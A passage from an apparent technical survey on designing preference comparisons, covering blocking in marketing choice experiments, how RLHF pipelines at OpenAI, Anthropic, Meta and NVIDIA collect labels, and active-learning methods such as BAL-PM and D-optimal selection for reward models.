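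In each of the three blocks, each attribute also differs between the two products in six of the nine choice sets. The macro doesn't optimize this directly, but it matters because a group that only saw pairs of products with equal prices would provide no information about price.

A perfect split is not always possible. In SAS's second example, the macro splits 18 pairs, chosen for a low D-error, into two blocks of nine. Level 3 of the first attribute appears only once among the first products, so only one block can have it there. The correlation between the block number and the first product's first attribute is 0.25. In the thread *R-package that allows for using blocks*, Michiel Bliemer, a moderator of the user forum for the design program Ngene, writes that orthogonal designs allow blocks with perfect level balance, but efficient designs allow only an approximation.

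An orthogonal design can be divided into blocks without a search. *Using a stated preference discrete choice experiment to assess societal value* split 36 pairs of healthcare scenarios into two blocks of 18 by taking a factorial design with one more column than there were attributes and using the extra column as the block number. The blocks balance automatically because all the columns are independent of each other.

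### Factorial blocks as choice sets

In *Using blocked fractional factorial designs to construct discrete choice experiments*, Jaynes, Wong and Xu (2016) use the theory of blocked factorial designs to construct choice sets rather than to divide them among respondents. Each block is a single choice set, and every respondent sees all the blocks. Their method is useful when two attributes interact, so that the value of one depends on the level of the other. With it, researchers know in advance which interactions the survey can measure.

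Jaynes, Xu and Wong (2017), in *Minimum aberration designs for discrete choice experiments*, give an example with five attributes, A to E, each with two levels, + and −. There are 32 possible profiles. The researcher keeps the 16 in which the sign of E equals the product of the signs of A, B, C and D. These 16 then form four choice sets of four, according to the signs of the products A×B and A×C. The choice set in which both products are positive looks like this:

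| Option | A | B | C | D | E | A×B | A×D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| 2 | + | + | + | − | − | + | − |
| 3 | − | − | − | + | − | + | − |
| 4 | − | − | − | − | + | + | + |

Each attribute is + in two options and − in two, so the choice gives information about all five. A×D also varies across the options. But A×B is + in every option, so an interaction between A and B adds the same amount to each option and cannot affect the choice. The same is true of A×C and B×C, and none of the three interactions can affect the choice in any of the four choice sets. The survey can therefore measure the five separate effects and the other seven of the ten pairwise interactions.

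To check this, Jaynes and colleagues simulated 500 respondents whose choices depended on three interactions: A×C and B×E, each with a weight of 0.25, and A×D, with a weight of −0.25. The estimates were −0.246 for A×D and 0.239 for B×E. A×C could not be estimated, but it did not distort the other estimates. When the model left out all the interactions, the estimated weights on A and E were 0.60 and 0.39, although both true weights were 0.5.

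Another way of forming the 16 profiles had a less obvious problem. It gave A×C and B×E the same pattern of signs, so their effects could only be estimated together. The estimate was 0.467, close to the sum of their true weights. An analyst who believed that only A×C mattered would have estimated its weight at nearly twice the true value.

The 2016 method thus requires the researcher to know which interactions matter, because it gives up the ability to measure the others. In the 2017 paper, Jaynes and colleagues object that researchers often do not know this. Jaynes and colleagues instead choose designs that can measure as many combinations of interactions as possible.

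### Planned against random allocation

Many researchers don't plan their blocks at all. They let the survey software give each respondent a random subset of the questions. Singh, Das and Chai (2019), in *Optimal Paired Choice Block Designs*, ask whether planning can do better. They add a constant for each respondent to the model, so that a person's choice between two products depends on

w·ψ + β,

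where β differs from person to person. Großmann (2020), in *On the meaning of block effects in paired comparison choice experiments*, describes such constants as a proposed way to model differences between respondents. They cover only one kind of difference. Whatever a person adds to the value of both products cancels out of the comparison, so β can only be a tendency to pick the first product shown, or the second if β is negative.

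Someone who leans towards the first product provides information about w only through the variation among their own questions. If all answers are equally likely, the respondent's contribution to the information matrix changes from ¼Σψᵢψᵢᵀ to

¼ Σᵢ (ψᵢ − ψ̄)(ψᵢ − ψ̄)ᵀ,

where ψ̄ is the average feature difference in that person's block. The two expressions are equal if ψ̄ is zero. So if a design is optimal without the constants, it stays optimal when one can split it into blocks whose feature differences each sum to zero. SAS's three blocks have this property, since every level is equally common in the first and the second products. Singh and colleagues work out when and how an optimal design can be split without losing its optimality, and they construct several such designs. Nyarko (2019), in *Optimal Paired Comparison Block Designs*, adds more for attributes with two levels.

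The formula also gives the size of the gain. Suppose the feature differences of all N questions sum to zero and the researcher splits the questions at random into b equal blocks. On average, the share of the information that the constants use up is

(b − 1) / (N − 1).

This loss is 2/26, or about 8%, for 27 choice sets in three blocks, and would be about 6% for the JMP team's 120 pairs in eight blocks. Planned blocks can reduce it to zero. The loss is roughly one question's worth of information per person, so it is small when each person answers ten or more questions. If each person answered only two, random allocation would lose about half the information.

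If nobody leans towards either side and the analyst leaves the constants out, the allocation makes no difference to the D-error, because the information from each answer adds up whoever gives it. Bliemer's advice on the forum is therefore reasonable for surveys of the usual length. He considers random allocation fine in most cases, unless the researcher wants to be sure every respondent sees a good range of levels.

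### Different designs for people with different tastes

The constants do not account for differences in taste, such as one person caring about price and another about quality. Sándor and Wedel (2005), in *Heterogeneous conjoint choice designs*, propose giving different designs to different groups of respondents. They assign the designs at random rather than by taste, so they need no information about the respondents in advance.

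The gain comes from asking more varied questions. *Differentiated Bayesian Conjoint Choice Designs* (Sándor and Wedel, 2003), the working paper behind the article, proves that the best set of designs for different respondents is at least as good as the best single design, because using one design for everyone is the special case in which all respondents' designs are equal.

In their simulations, the number of respondents and the number of questions for each person stay the same, whatever the number of designs. These are the average D-errors for five attributes and 18 pairs per person:

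| Number of designs | Attributes with three levels | Attributes with four levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.193 | 0.437 |
| 2 | 0.126 | 0.217 |
| 3 | 0.116 | 0.185 |
| 4 | 0.112 | 0.173 |
| 5 | 0.110 | 0.167 |

The second design brings most of the improvement, and Sándor and Wedel recommend stopping at five or six designs. The gain is larger with four levels, probably because a single design's 18 pairs are barely enough to estimate the 15 weights that four levels require. Five designs provide up to 90 different pairs.

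The table somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the single design in its first row came from a quick search. Sándor and Wedel also compared the method with a single Bayesian design that they had optimised more carefully. For three attributes with three levels and a confident prior, using several designs instead of one reduced the number of respondents needed by 5% to 15% if the true weights were close to the assumed ones, and by 35% to 55% if they were far away. For five attributes with four levels, the reductions ranged from 10% to over 90%. The reductions are largest when the true weights are large and unexpected, so that most questions have obvious answers. A more varied set of questions is then more likely to include some whose answers are hard to predict.

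The designs are easy to construct. Sándor and Wedel optimise each one separately, with a different random sample from the prior. Choosing each new design in light of the earlier ones brought hardly any further improvement. In the robotics experiments, by contrast, choosing queries separately led to near-duplicates. Repeating a design does much less harm than repeating a single question, because each design already covers all the attributes.

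The 2005 article extends the method to the mixed logit model, in which each person has their own weights and the analyst estimates both the average weights and how much people vary around them. In *Construction of Heterogeneous Conjoint Choice Designs*, Liu and Tang use this model to compare the method with a method of their own, which gives every respondent a unique set of questions. They first calculate what share of all answers each possible choice set should receive. In their example there are 85,320 possible sets of three products. They then deal the questions out:

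1. The first respondent gets the choice sets with the highest quotas.
2. Each of those quotas falls by one.
3. The next respondent gets the sets with the highest remaining quotas, and so on.

No respondent sees the same question twice. With 120 respondents and 10 or 15 questions each, the resulting design was almost 100% as efficient as the best possible design. Six separately optimised designs reached 83% to 89%. Randomised designs from Sawtooth, a widely used survey program, reached 55%, so they would need about 1.8 times as many respondents as the best design.

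These figures don't measure the difference between planned and random allocation, because Sawtooth's program assumes that all weights are zero, while the other two methods used the true average weights and the true variation between people. When the average weights really were zero and people hardly differed, Sawtooth's efficiency rose to 83%. The D-error in this comparison also adds up the information from each choice set as if a different person had answered it, so it doesn't depend on who gets which questions.

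The advantage mostly disappeared for estimates of each individual's weights. The randomised designs were significantly worse than the six optimised ones in only one of seven simulated settings, where the average weights were large and people's tastes were similar. Liu and Tang point out that the optimised designs are chosen to give precise estimates for the population, which are not necessarily the most useful for individuals.

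### Redesigning the questions after a first wave

In all these methods, the researcher fixes every question before anyone answers. Arora and Huber (2001), in *Improving Parameter Estimates and Model Prediction by Aggregate Customization in Choice Experiments*, instead use early estimates of the weights to build a better design for the average respondent. As Sándor and Wedel describe it, a pilot sample answers first, the analyst estimates the weights, and the remaining respondents get a design based on those estimates. In a field study, Arora and Huber found that this improved both the estimates of individuals' weights and the predictions of their choices. They also suggest simulating the survey beforehand to see whether redesigning it is worthwhile.

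The pilot can be small. *Patient preferences for diagnostic imaging services* estimated preliminary weights from a pilot of 20 respondents and used them in Ngene to produce the main design.

In the nine-profile example from the previous section, the researcher was 90% sure that the weights were (1, 1) but thought they might be (1, −1). Suppose a pilot with 20 people uses the design for zero weights. If the weights are (1, 1), 98% of people choose (2, 2) over (0, 0), while if they are (1, −1), people split evenly. Twenty answers to this question are practically certain to distinguish the two cases. The researcher can then give the remaining respondents a design with a D-error of 1.54, whichever case is true, compared with an average of 1.69 for the best design without a pilot.

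This is close to active learning with two batches, except that the second batch goes to new people, so the pilot results help only if the new respondents resemble those in the pilot. Liu and Tang, citing Arora and Huber, note that using prior estimates helps most when the average weights are large and people differ little. If half the respondents love a feature and the other half hate it, its average weight is about zero, and a design for the average respondent suits neither half.

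Sándor and Wedel suggest extending the idea in online surveys, where a program could construct each new design from the answers so far, but they leave this for later research. Such a program would in effect be a batch learner that works through a whole population of respondents.

### Blocks within a batch

A batch is all the questions sent out before the next model update. A block is the part of a batch given to one person or group, and the model is not updated between blocks. The 27 choice sets in SAS's example form one batch of three blocks. If one person answers ten queries from a robot and the program then updates the model and chooses ten more, there are two batches, neither divided into blocks.

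A batch and its blocks both need variety, but for different reasons. A batch needs it because nobody can use the first answers to avoid repetition in the later questions. This holds whether similar queries go to the same person or to different people. Each block needs variety so that the blocks resemble each other and differences between people aren't mistaken for differences between attributes. A batch can be ideally varied as a whole and still have bad blocks, for example if one group gets all the questions about speed and another gets all those about distance.

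A batch split among many people, such as RLHF annotators, therefore needs balance at both levels. One could first choose a varied batch with any of the methods from robotics, then swap queries between people until their shares have similar features. Swapping the two options within a query can also help, because it reverses the sign of ψ and can bring a share's average feature difference closer to zero without changing the question.

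The robotics methods include no such step. Biyik and colleagues suggest sending a batch to several people at once but require them to have the same or nearly the same preferences. If that holds and nobody favours one side of the screen, it doesn't matter who answers which query. But in their tossing task, some people preferred the near basket and others the far one. If the two groups were the same size and had equally strong preferences, the pooled answers would be evenly split. As more answers came in, the learner would assign more and more probability to the basket making little or no difference, although everyone in the group cared about it.

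## How large RLHF pipelines collect preference labels

The robot learners in the earlier sections sent ten queries to one person at a time. Developers of large language models send tens of thousands to a whole workforce of annotators. They usually work in rounds:

1. The developer gathers prompts, such as questions or requests for a piece of writing.
2. One or more language models write at least two responses to each prompt.
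3. Annotators compare the responses.
4. The developer trains a reward model on the answers, then uses reinforcement learning to make the language model produce responses that score well.
5. The improved language model writes the responses for the next round.

Each annotation round sends out one batch of queries, and practical matters like hiring, retraining and checking labels affect that batch at least as much as informativeness does.

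### Several responses ranked at once

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. About 40 contractors did the labelling. OpenAI trained the reward model on roughly 33,000 prompts. Customers submitted 80% of these, and the contractors wrote the rest.

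To save time, OpenAI asked annotators to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Ranking K responses answers K(K − 1)/2 preference queries at once, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. The whole dataset contained between roughly 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

These pairs overlap heavily. In a linear model, the feature difference between responses A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C, so all 36 feature differences among nine responses are combinations of just eight. A ranking of nine responses also has only 9! = 362,880 possible outcomes, so it can provide at most about 18.5 bits, compared with 36 bits for 36 unrelated pairs. But the annotator has to read only nine responses, instead of the 72 in 36 unrelated pairs.

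Because the pairs overlapped, the reward model overfitted in a single pass when OpenAI shuffled them all into one dataset. With nine responses to a prompt, each response appears in eight pairs, so the model was trained on the same text in eight separate updates. Ouyang and colleagues solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt in a single training step and averaging over them. The reward model then had to process each response only once, and it predicted held-out comparisons much better.

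Ouyang and colleagues note that the cycle can start again with each improved model. But most of the responses their labelers compared came from models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning, so InstructGPT's labels were closer to one large batch than to a series of rounds.

### Weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic repeated the cycle more often. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model. At each turn they saw two responses, picked the more helpful one and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. In a separate task, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful one.

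Anthropic collected the data in three stages. The last column of this table shows how often its final reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choices on held-out helpfulness comparisons:

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmfulness comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Initial model, best of several samples | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
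| Models updated about once a week | 22,000 | none | 67% |

In the second stage, the model usually wrote 16 responses and an early reward model picked the best. The third stage lasted about five weeks, so each round produced around 4,400 comparisons.

Anthropic updated the models because a reward model becomes less reliable on responses better than those it has learned from, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards such responses. Comparisons between the newest model's responses provide training data on these better responses, though the falling accuracy in the table suggests that good responses are harder to tell apart.

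To test whether the newer data helped, Bai and colleagues trained two assistants on equal amounts of helpfulness data. One learned from 44,000 comparisons between the initial model's responses, the other from about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant. This is good evidence that labels on better responses are more useful, but it does not show that rounds should be weekly, since two thirds of the mixture came from the stages before the weekly updates. The crowdworkers had probably also improved by the later stages.

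*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, an average of more than 70,000 per batch. The batches grew as Meta hired more annotators and the existing ones became faster. Annotators also marked how much better the preferred response was on a four-level scale. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers publish about their alignment data, Meta trained the reward model to put a wider gap between the scores of two responses when the preference was stronger.

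*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes how Meta began with 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets and kept using them throughout. A new query could therefore be redundant because it repeated something in the older data, even if it resembled nothing else in its batch.

As the models improved, annotators gave more and more pairs the weakest ratings, such as "negligibly better" or "unsure". *Llama 2* attributes this to annotators having to choose between two equally good responses. Pairs that annotators are unsure about are usually informative, but two good responses from the same model may be nearly identical, in which case the label adds little information. A near-tie between a brief, accurate response and a long, thorough one would be far more useful.

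*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a step that should help with this. In each of six rounds, Meta took the two responses to each prompt from two different models. The models could differ in their training data and methods, and one might be especially good at code, for example. Meta also made the prompts harder as the models improved and aimed them at the models' weak areas.

Meta trained the Llama 3 reward model on all the comparisons it had collected, but used only the latest batches for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Comparisons between responses from earlier versions of the model still show what people prefer, which is presumably why the reward model could use them, but they are less helpful for correcting the current model.

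### A recent dataset with several annotators per pair

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of human preferences that NVIDIA released in March 2025. The dataset contains 40,476 pairs of responses, each labelled by three to five people. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions covered general requests, science and mathematics, programming, and 13 languages other than English. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, programming annotators needed work experience as software engineers, and annotators for the other languages had to be fluent in them.

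The dataset is a single batch intended for training many reward models, rather than a series collected over rounds as one model improved. Two different models answered each prompt, from a pool of 17 that were popular in August 2024. Users of the dataset accept that the responses will be older than the model they want to improve.

Annotators rated each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), leaving out zero, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. NVIDIA then filtered the answers:

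1. It dropped any pair for which at least one annotator had called both responses invalid.
2. It kept the three ratings that agreed most with each other.
3. It dropped the pair if even these three were more than two points apart.
4. It averaged the three ratings and rounded the result.

If five people rate a pair −2, −1, −1, 1 and 3, the filter keeps the first three ratings and the label becomes −1. The two people who preferred the second response have no influence on it. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement, but they acknowledge that the filter contributed to this high score.

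NVIDIA kept pairs with a score of zero in the public dataset but did not train reward models on them. Bai and colleagues also discarded comparisons with the weakest available preference. Any selection method that looks for answers close to fifty-fifty will therefore choose some pairs whose labels the developer later throws away.

### AI feedback as a substitute for human labels

Language models can also provide preference labels. Wang and colleagues list nine public preference datasets from 2022 to 2025. People labelled five of them, GPT-4 labelled two, and the other two combine older datasets with both kinds of label. The list covers only a selection of public datasets, so we can't infer from it what share of labels in commercial pipelines comes from AI.

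Wang and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on GPT-4. It tends to favour its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it. It also reached only 86.0% accuracy on RewardBench, a test of how well a judge picks the better response, well below the best reward models trained on human labels. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because they also criticise RewardBench for artefacts that can distort its results, and GPT-4 is now an old model. A newer judge might well do better, though it could also be biased towards its own style.

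They also point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists for annotation in 2025, despite having the strongest models. This hiring shows that human labels still had some use, but it doesn't show how many labels the companies bought or for which tasks.

In mathematics and some programming tasks, a program can check the answer, so neither people nor AI judges have to compare responses. Human preferences remain more important for tasks with no such check, such as writing a story. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, treats both AI feedback and automatic checks as extensions of RLHF.

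Choosing queries carefully matters less as more of the labels come from AI. An AI judge answers within seconds and at low cost, so a developer can tolerate some redundant queries. Careful selection matters most when each label takes an expert's time.

Developers publish too little for a more precise account. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) notes that outsiders cannot fully access the data, models and training details behind Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude. *Decoding Alignment* found no further information on how preference data were used in the work that followed Llama 2. That seems slightly too strong, since the Llama 3 report describes which batches went into which kind of training. Even recent research papers can omit important details. Google DeepMind's paper on label-efficient RLHF, discussed below, takes its prompts from an internal collection and deliberately leaves out details needed to reproduce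 the results.

### What annotation requires of a batch

These projects suggest six constraints on a batch of preference queries:

| Constraint | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Both responses must answer the same prompt | Content |
| The responses should come from a recent model | Timing, and the largest sensible size |
| Labels return after a delay | Timing, and the smallest sensible size |
| Pairs from one prompt are correlated | Content |
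| Annotators differ | Content, including who gets which pair |
| Several people label the same pair | Number of different pairs |

The first constraint makes the candidate pool much smaller. If a model writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, there are 120 possible pairs per prompt and 7,680 in total, compared with over 520,000 without the constraint. Anything that depends only on the prompt cancels out of the feature difference, so no pair can show whether people prefer a good answer to one prompt over a good answer to another.

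In Anthropic's set-up, crowdworkers made up the first message on the spot, so there was no pool of prompts to choose from. What they wrote next depended on which response they had just picked. An algorithm could have chosen which two responses to show, but it couldn't have planned the whole batch in advance.

The second and third constraints conflict. In a large batch, many responses come from a model that would already have improved if it had been trained on the first labels, but small batches require frequent retraining. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) attributes the use of very large batches to the cost of updating a language model. According to Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, developers also often assemble comparisons in advance because this makes human labelling easier to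 coordinate. They usually generate a few responses per prompt and have annotators label either one pair or all pairs.

InstructGPT illustrates the fourth constraint. A developer with a budget for 36 labels will usually learn more by spreading them over different prompts than by using them all on one. The exception is when annotators rank all the responses to a prompt, because a full ranking costs less per pair.

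OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other on which response was better about 73% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63% of a sample of comparisons. This disagreement comes partly from carelessness and partly from differences in taste, and one label per pair is not enough to tell them apart. To save money, OpenAI still had most comparisons labelled only once.

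A rough calculation suggests that a developer with a fixed budget gets more information by labeling new pairs than by collecting repeated labels on the same pair. Suppose every pair has one better response, and each annotator independently picks it with the same probability. An agreement rate of 73% then implies that annotators are right about 84% of the time, and the majority of three would be right 93% of the time. But three labels on one pair provide about 0.71 bits about which response is better, while one label on each of three unrelated pairs provides 1.09 bits in total. Repeated labels are still useful for identifying careless annotators and unclear questions.

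### What waiting for a round costs

In a large round, annotators compare responses that the language model would no longer write if it had already learned from the first part of the batch. Like any batch, a large round also risks redundant queries. The worst-case bound from robotics isn't useful at this scale because it grows with the batch size, which averaged more than 70,000 for Llama 2.

Small rounds cost computing time, especially if the developer trains new models from scratch each time on all the data collected so far. With R equal rounds, the first run uses 1/R of the data, the second 2/R, and so on, so that the total comes to

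(R + 1) / 2

times the cost of training once on everything. Eight rounds cost 4.5 times as much as one, and a thousand rounds would cost about 500 times as much. Anthropic did retrain its models in every round. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes this kind of repeated annotation and retraining as effective but expensive and slow.

Updating existing models a little at a time would avoid the repeated training. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tried this at Google DeepMind. They used a language model with nine billion parameters and 200,000 different prompts, and compared four ways of collecting labels:

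| Method | Models change after | Pair shown for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | all labels | two random responses from the initial model |
| Periodic | every 25,600 labels | two random responses from the latest model |
| Online | every 64 labels | two random responses out of 16 from the current model |
| Information-directed | every 64 labels | the two out of 16 with the most uncertain comparison |

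For the information-directed method, the team attached 100 pairs of small neural networks to the reward model. Each pair estimates the probability that a person would prefer one response to the other. The algorithm sends the two responses for which these estimates vary most to be labeled, much like the disagreement score in B-Pref.

In one of the paper's prompts, the task is to judge whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the most variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", where a person's choice would be informative.

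With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed method did as well as the offline method with 200,000. The online learners updated their models after every batch of 64 labels, or about 310 times in the first 20,000. The periodic method would still have been in its first round at that point, so it would not yet have differed from offline collection.

Only part of the tenfold gain comes from shorter rounds, because the online methods also train the language model differently. Earlier online algorithms tended to collapse after some number of batches, and Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal. Their online methods also learn from the best and worst of the 16 responses, as judged by the reward model. The periodic method is closest to the offline one, so comparing those two best shows the effect of round length. The periodic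 method did much better than offline collection, but the paper shows this result only as a curve.

The paper also projects that a million labels would be as useful as a billion offline ones. This projection extends the offline curve to about 5,000 times the 200,000 labels in the experiment, so I would treat it as speculation.

All the labels in this study came from a simulated annotator, a reward model that Google had trained on real human choices. Unlike human annotators, it labels pairs instantly, does not tire, and applies one consistent set of preferences. Human annotators could probably work fast enough for this method. At Llama 2's average rate, 64 labels would arrive about every nine minutes, and at the rate of Anthropic's weekly rounds, about every two and a half hours. But if 500 people are each working on a pair, nearly eight batches of 64 are in progress at any moment, so many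 labels would concern a slightly older model. Checks like NVIDIA's, which need at least three ratings per pair, would add further delay.

### Diversity rules and the assignment of annotators

Asghari and colleagues choose the most informative pair for each prompt separately, without comparing the 64 queries in a batch with each other. They take the prompts in random order and leave the selection of prompts to future work. A batch of 64 prompts from a varied collection of 200,000 probably contains little repetition, but similar questions are much more likely in a weekly batch of 70,000.

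The other projects encourage variety mainly through the prompts and the models:

- OpenAI removed prompts that shared a long opening passage with another prompt, and accepted at most 200 from any one user.
- Anthropic discouraged crowdworkers from repeating themselves. It also used several versions of its model at once, because reinforcement learning makes a model's responses less varied.
- Meta took the two responses in each Llama 3 pair from different models, partly to make the data more diverse.
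- NVIDIA sampled prompts by topic and complexity, or by language. The languages kept roughly the shares they had in the source data, so Python made up 38% of the programming pairs and Chinese 30% of the multilingual ones.

OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA don't describe any rule for comparing pairs with each other, as a determinantal point process or D-error does. Filtering prompts is only a partial substitute. Removing prompts that share an opening would miss two requests for the same poem in different words. More importantly, prompts on unrelated topics can lead to the same preference query. If one pair contains a short and a long answer about tax law, and another a short and a long answer about gardening, both may mainly measure whether people like long answers. A topic quota would count the pairs as different, although their feature differences could be nearly identical.

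Using two different models has a similar limitation. It makes the responses within a pair less alike, which lengthens ψ. But if one model always writes longer answers, every pair will differ in length, and the batch as a whole may be repetitive.

None of these three developers describes using balanced blocks of the kind that marketing researchers use, either. Anthropic's crowdworkers chose their own topics, and when the company first reviewed them, about 20 people had produced about 80% of the data, so a few people's preferences could affect the data on whole subjects. OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of contractors in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time, which suggests that differences between annotators mattered only moderately.

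NVIDIA assigned annotators by expertise, which makes sense for judging code or Korean prose. Scale AI supplied annotators for general, scientific and programming prompts, and another company, Translated, supplied them for multilingual prompts. Scale AI's annotators mostly gave clear preferences, while Translated's ratings clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced more similar responses. The data cannot separate these explanations because no prompt category went to both companies. Giving both groups the same few hundred English pairs would have helped to separate the two explanations.

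## Selecting batches for language models, and tests against random choice

Any method for choosing language-model comparisons has to beat random selection. A random draw requires no extra computation, and a batch drawn from a varied pool is usually fairly varied. Since 2024, several groups have tested whether ideas like those from robotics and marketing do better than random selection, and their results conflict.

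### Why the most uncertain pairs share a prompt

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) uses Reddit TL;DR, a dataset in which people compared two summaries of the same Reddit post. The pool available for selection has 92,858 pairs but only about 14,000 different posts, or six to seven pairs per post. People had already labelled every pair, so Melo and colleagues could test selection rules on real human answers by hiding the labels and revealing each one only when the algorithm selected that pair.

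Their informativeness score is mutual information, as in the robotics work. Estimating it required several reward models whose predictions could differ. Training several large language models would have been very expensive, so they ran one seven-billion-parameter model over the whole pool, stored its last-layer features, and trained an ensemble of small networks on those features.

Taking the 320 highest scores, a rule this literature calls BALD, worked no better on Reddit posts than choosing at random. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving had reported the same result in 2022. Melo and colleagues attributed it partly to poor uncertainty estimates and partly to repeated posts. If the networks disagree about what makes a good summary of one post, they will probably disagree about most pairs of summaries of that post. Only about 70% of the prompts in a BALD batch were distinct, and some posts appeared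 ten times or more in the first batch. Switching to language models with 70 or 140 billion parameters did not improve BALD's results.

### A penalty for crowded prompts

Their method, BAL-PM, adds a second term that favours prompts unlike those already selected. They represent each prompt x by the language model's last-layer features and measure two things. D(x) is twice the distance from x to its 13th nearest neighbour among all prompts, so it is large where prompts are sparse. n(x) is the number of selected prompts that are closer to x than that neighbour. With the settings they chose, and leaving out a constant, the score of a pair is

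U + β · [log D(x) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n(x))],

where U is the pair's mutual information and β is 0.01. The sum in round brackets is zero if n(x) is zero.

Suppose two pairs from the same post have U = 0.050 and 0.048, and a pair from an unrelated post in an equally sparse region has U = 0.042. BALD would select both pairs from the first post. BAL-PM selects the pair with 0.050, which raises n for that post from 0 to 1 and lowers the score of its other pair by 0.01, to 0.038. The pair from the unrelated post now has the higher score, so BAL-PM selects it next. A second selection near the first post would lower the remaining pair's score by another 0.005, and a third by about 0.003.

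The whole algorithm works like this:

1. Run the language model over the pool once, store the features and calculate D for every prompt.
2. Train the ensemble on the labels collected so far.
3. Calculate U for every pair in the pool.
4. Move the pair with the highest combined score into the batch and update n for the prompts around it.
5. Repeat step 4 until the batch has 320 pairs.
6. Collect the labels and return to step 2.

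U stays fixed while the batch fills and only the counts change, and updating them takes very little computing time. The counts also include prompts from earlier batches, so BAL-PM discourages repeats over the whole run, whereas the determinantal point process (DPP) in the robotics experiments compared queries only within one batch.

Melo and colleagues derived the second term from an estimate of the entropy of the selected prompts, a measure of how widely they spread over the feature space. That estimate divides the sum by the number of features, which would be 4,096 for their smallest model, so the first neighbour would barely lower a prompt's score. They treated the divisor as a setting to tune and found that small values often worked better, so they used 1. With a divisor of 1, the term is better understood as a penalty on crowding than as a measurement of entropy.

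The penalty depends only on the prompts, so, like a topic quota, it can allow pairs with nearly the same feature difference ψ. It also discourages a second pair from the same post, even if one pair differs in accuracy and the other in tone. It removes the kind of repetition that BALD produced, but doesn't ensure that the batch covers different preferences. The penalty also favours isolated prompts, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that some of these may be nonsense.

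### What the penalty saved

Over 75 rounds, BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict held-out Reddit labels equally well. On comparisons of news summaries, which were not in the pool, it needed 68% fewer. With 24,000 labels, its predictions were about as good as those of a model trained on all 92,858. With the two larger language models, it still needed 31% to 33% fewer labels than random selection on Reddit.

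Removing either part of the score made the results worse. BAL-PM also beat three versions of BALD that make the batch more diverse by adding randomness to the selection. Melo and colleagues improved two other uncertainty scores by adding the crowding term to them.

Some of the saving probably comes from covering more posts. A random batch of 320 contains few repeated posts, but repeats accumulate across batches. If every post had the same number of pairs, 10,000 random labels would cover about 7,400 posts. An even simpler rule would be to choose pairs at random but take no second pair from a post until every post has one. The version of BAL-PM without the uncertainty score comes close to this rule and did worse than the full method, so coverage cannot explain the whole saving.

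Melo and colleagues also used a labelled validation set of 33,083 pairs, more than the algorithm ever selected, to tune the settings and decide when to stop training. They used the same set for random selection, so the comparison is fair, but a developer who starts with no labels would not have one.

Melo and colleagues measured how well a reward model predicts people's choices, not how well a language model trained with it performs. They argue that the two improve together, and support this with a toy simulation in which prompts and responses are single numbers. Later studies examined other selection rules, and some also evaluated the trained language model.

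### The information matrix on last-layer features

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses D-optimality, the criterion behind the marketing designs. Its reward model is a small network on top of a language model's features. The last hidden layer produces 64 numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Because the reward is linear in these numbers, the information matrix is again Σ p(1 − p)ψψᵀ, where ψ is the difference between the last-layer features of the two responses in a pair.

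The small last layer matters because the information matrix has a determinant of zero when the batch contains fewer pairs than the layer has weights, unless the designer adds prior information. A batch of 125 pairs can be enough for 64 weights. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, the features of LLaMA 7B have 4,096 dimensions and those of LLaMA 70B have 8,192, so a layer applied directly to the 7B features would need at least 4,096 pairs without prior information.

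They compared eight methods, including these seven:

| Method | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| D-opt | a large determinant of the information matrix |
| Past-aware D-opt | the same, counting pairs from earlier rounds |
| det(XtX) | the same as D-opt, but without the factor p(1 − p) |
| Entropy | predicted answers close to fifty-fifty |
| Maxdiff | the largest predicted differences in reward |
| Coreset | a batch that can stand in for the whole pool |
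| BatchBALD | high joint mutual information, as in Kirsch and colleagues' work |

The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and the responses came from three language models with two to eight billion parameters. In each round, the program drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, making 22,500 possible pairs, and the selection methods chose from 20,000 of them. Existing reward models labelled the pairs in place of annotators. Shen and colleagues then tested how well the new reward model ranked 500 responses to each of 2,000 further prompts, and how good its top-ranked response was.

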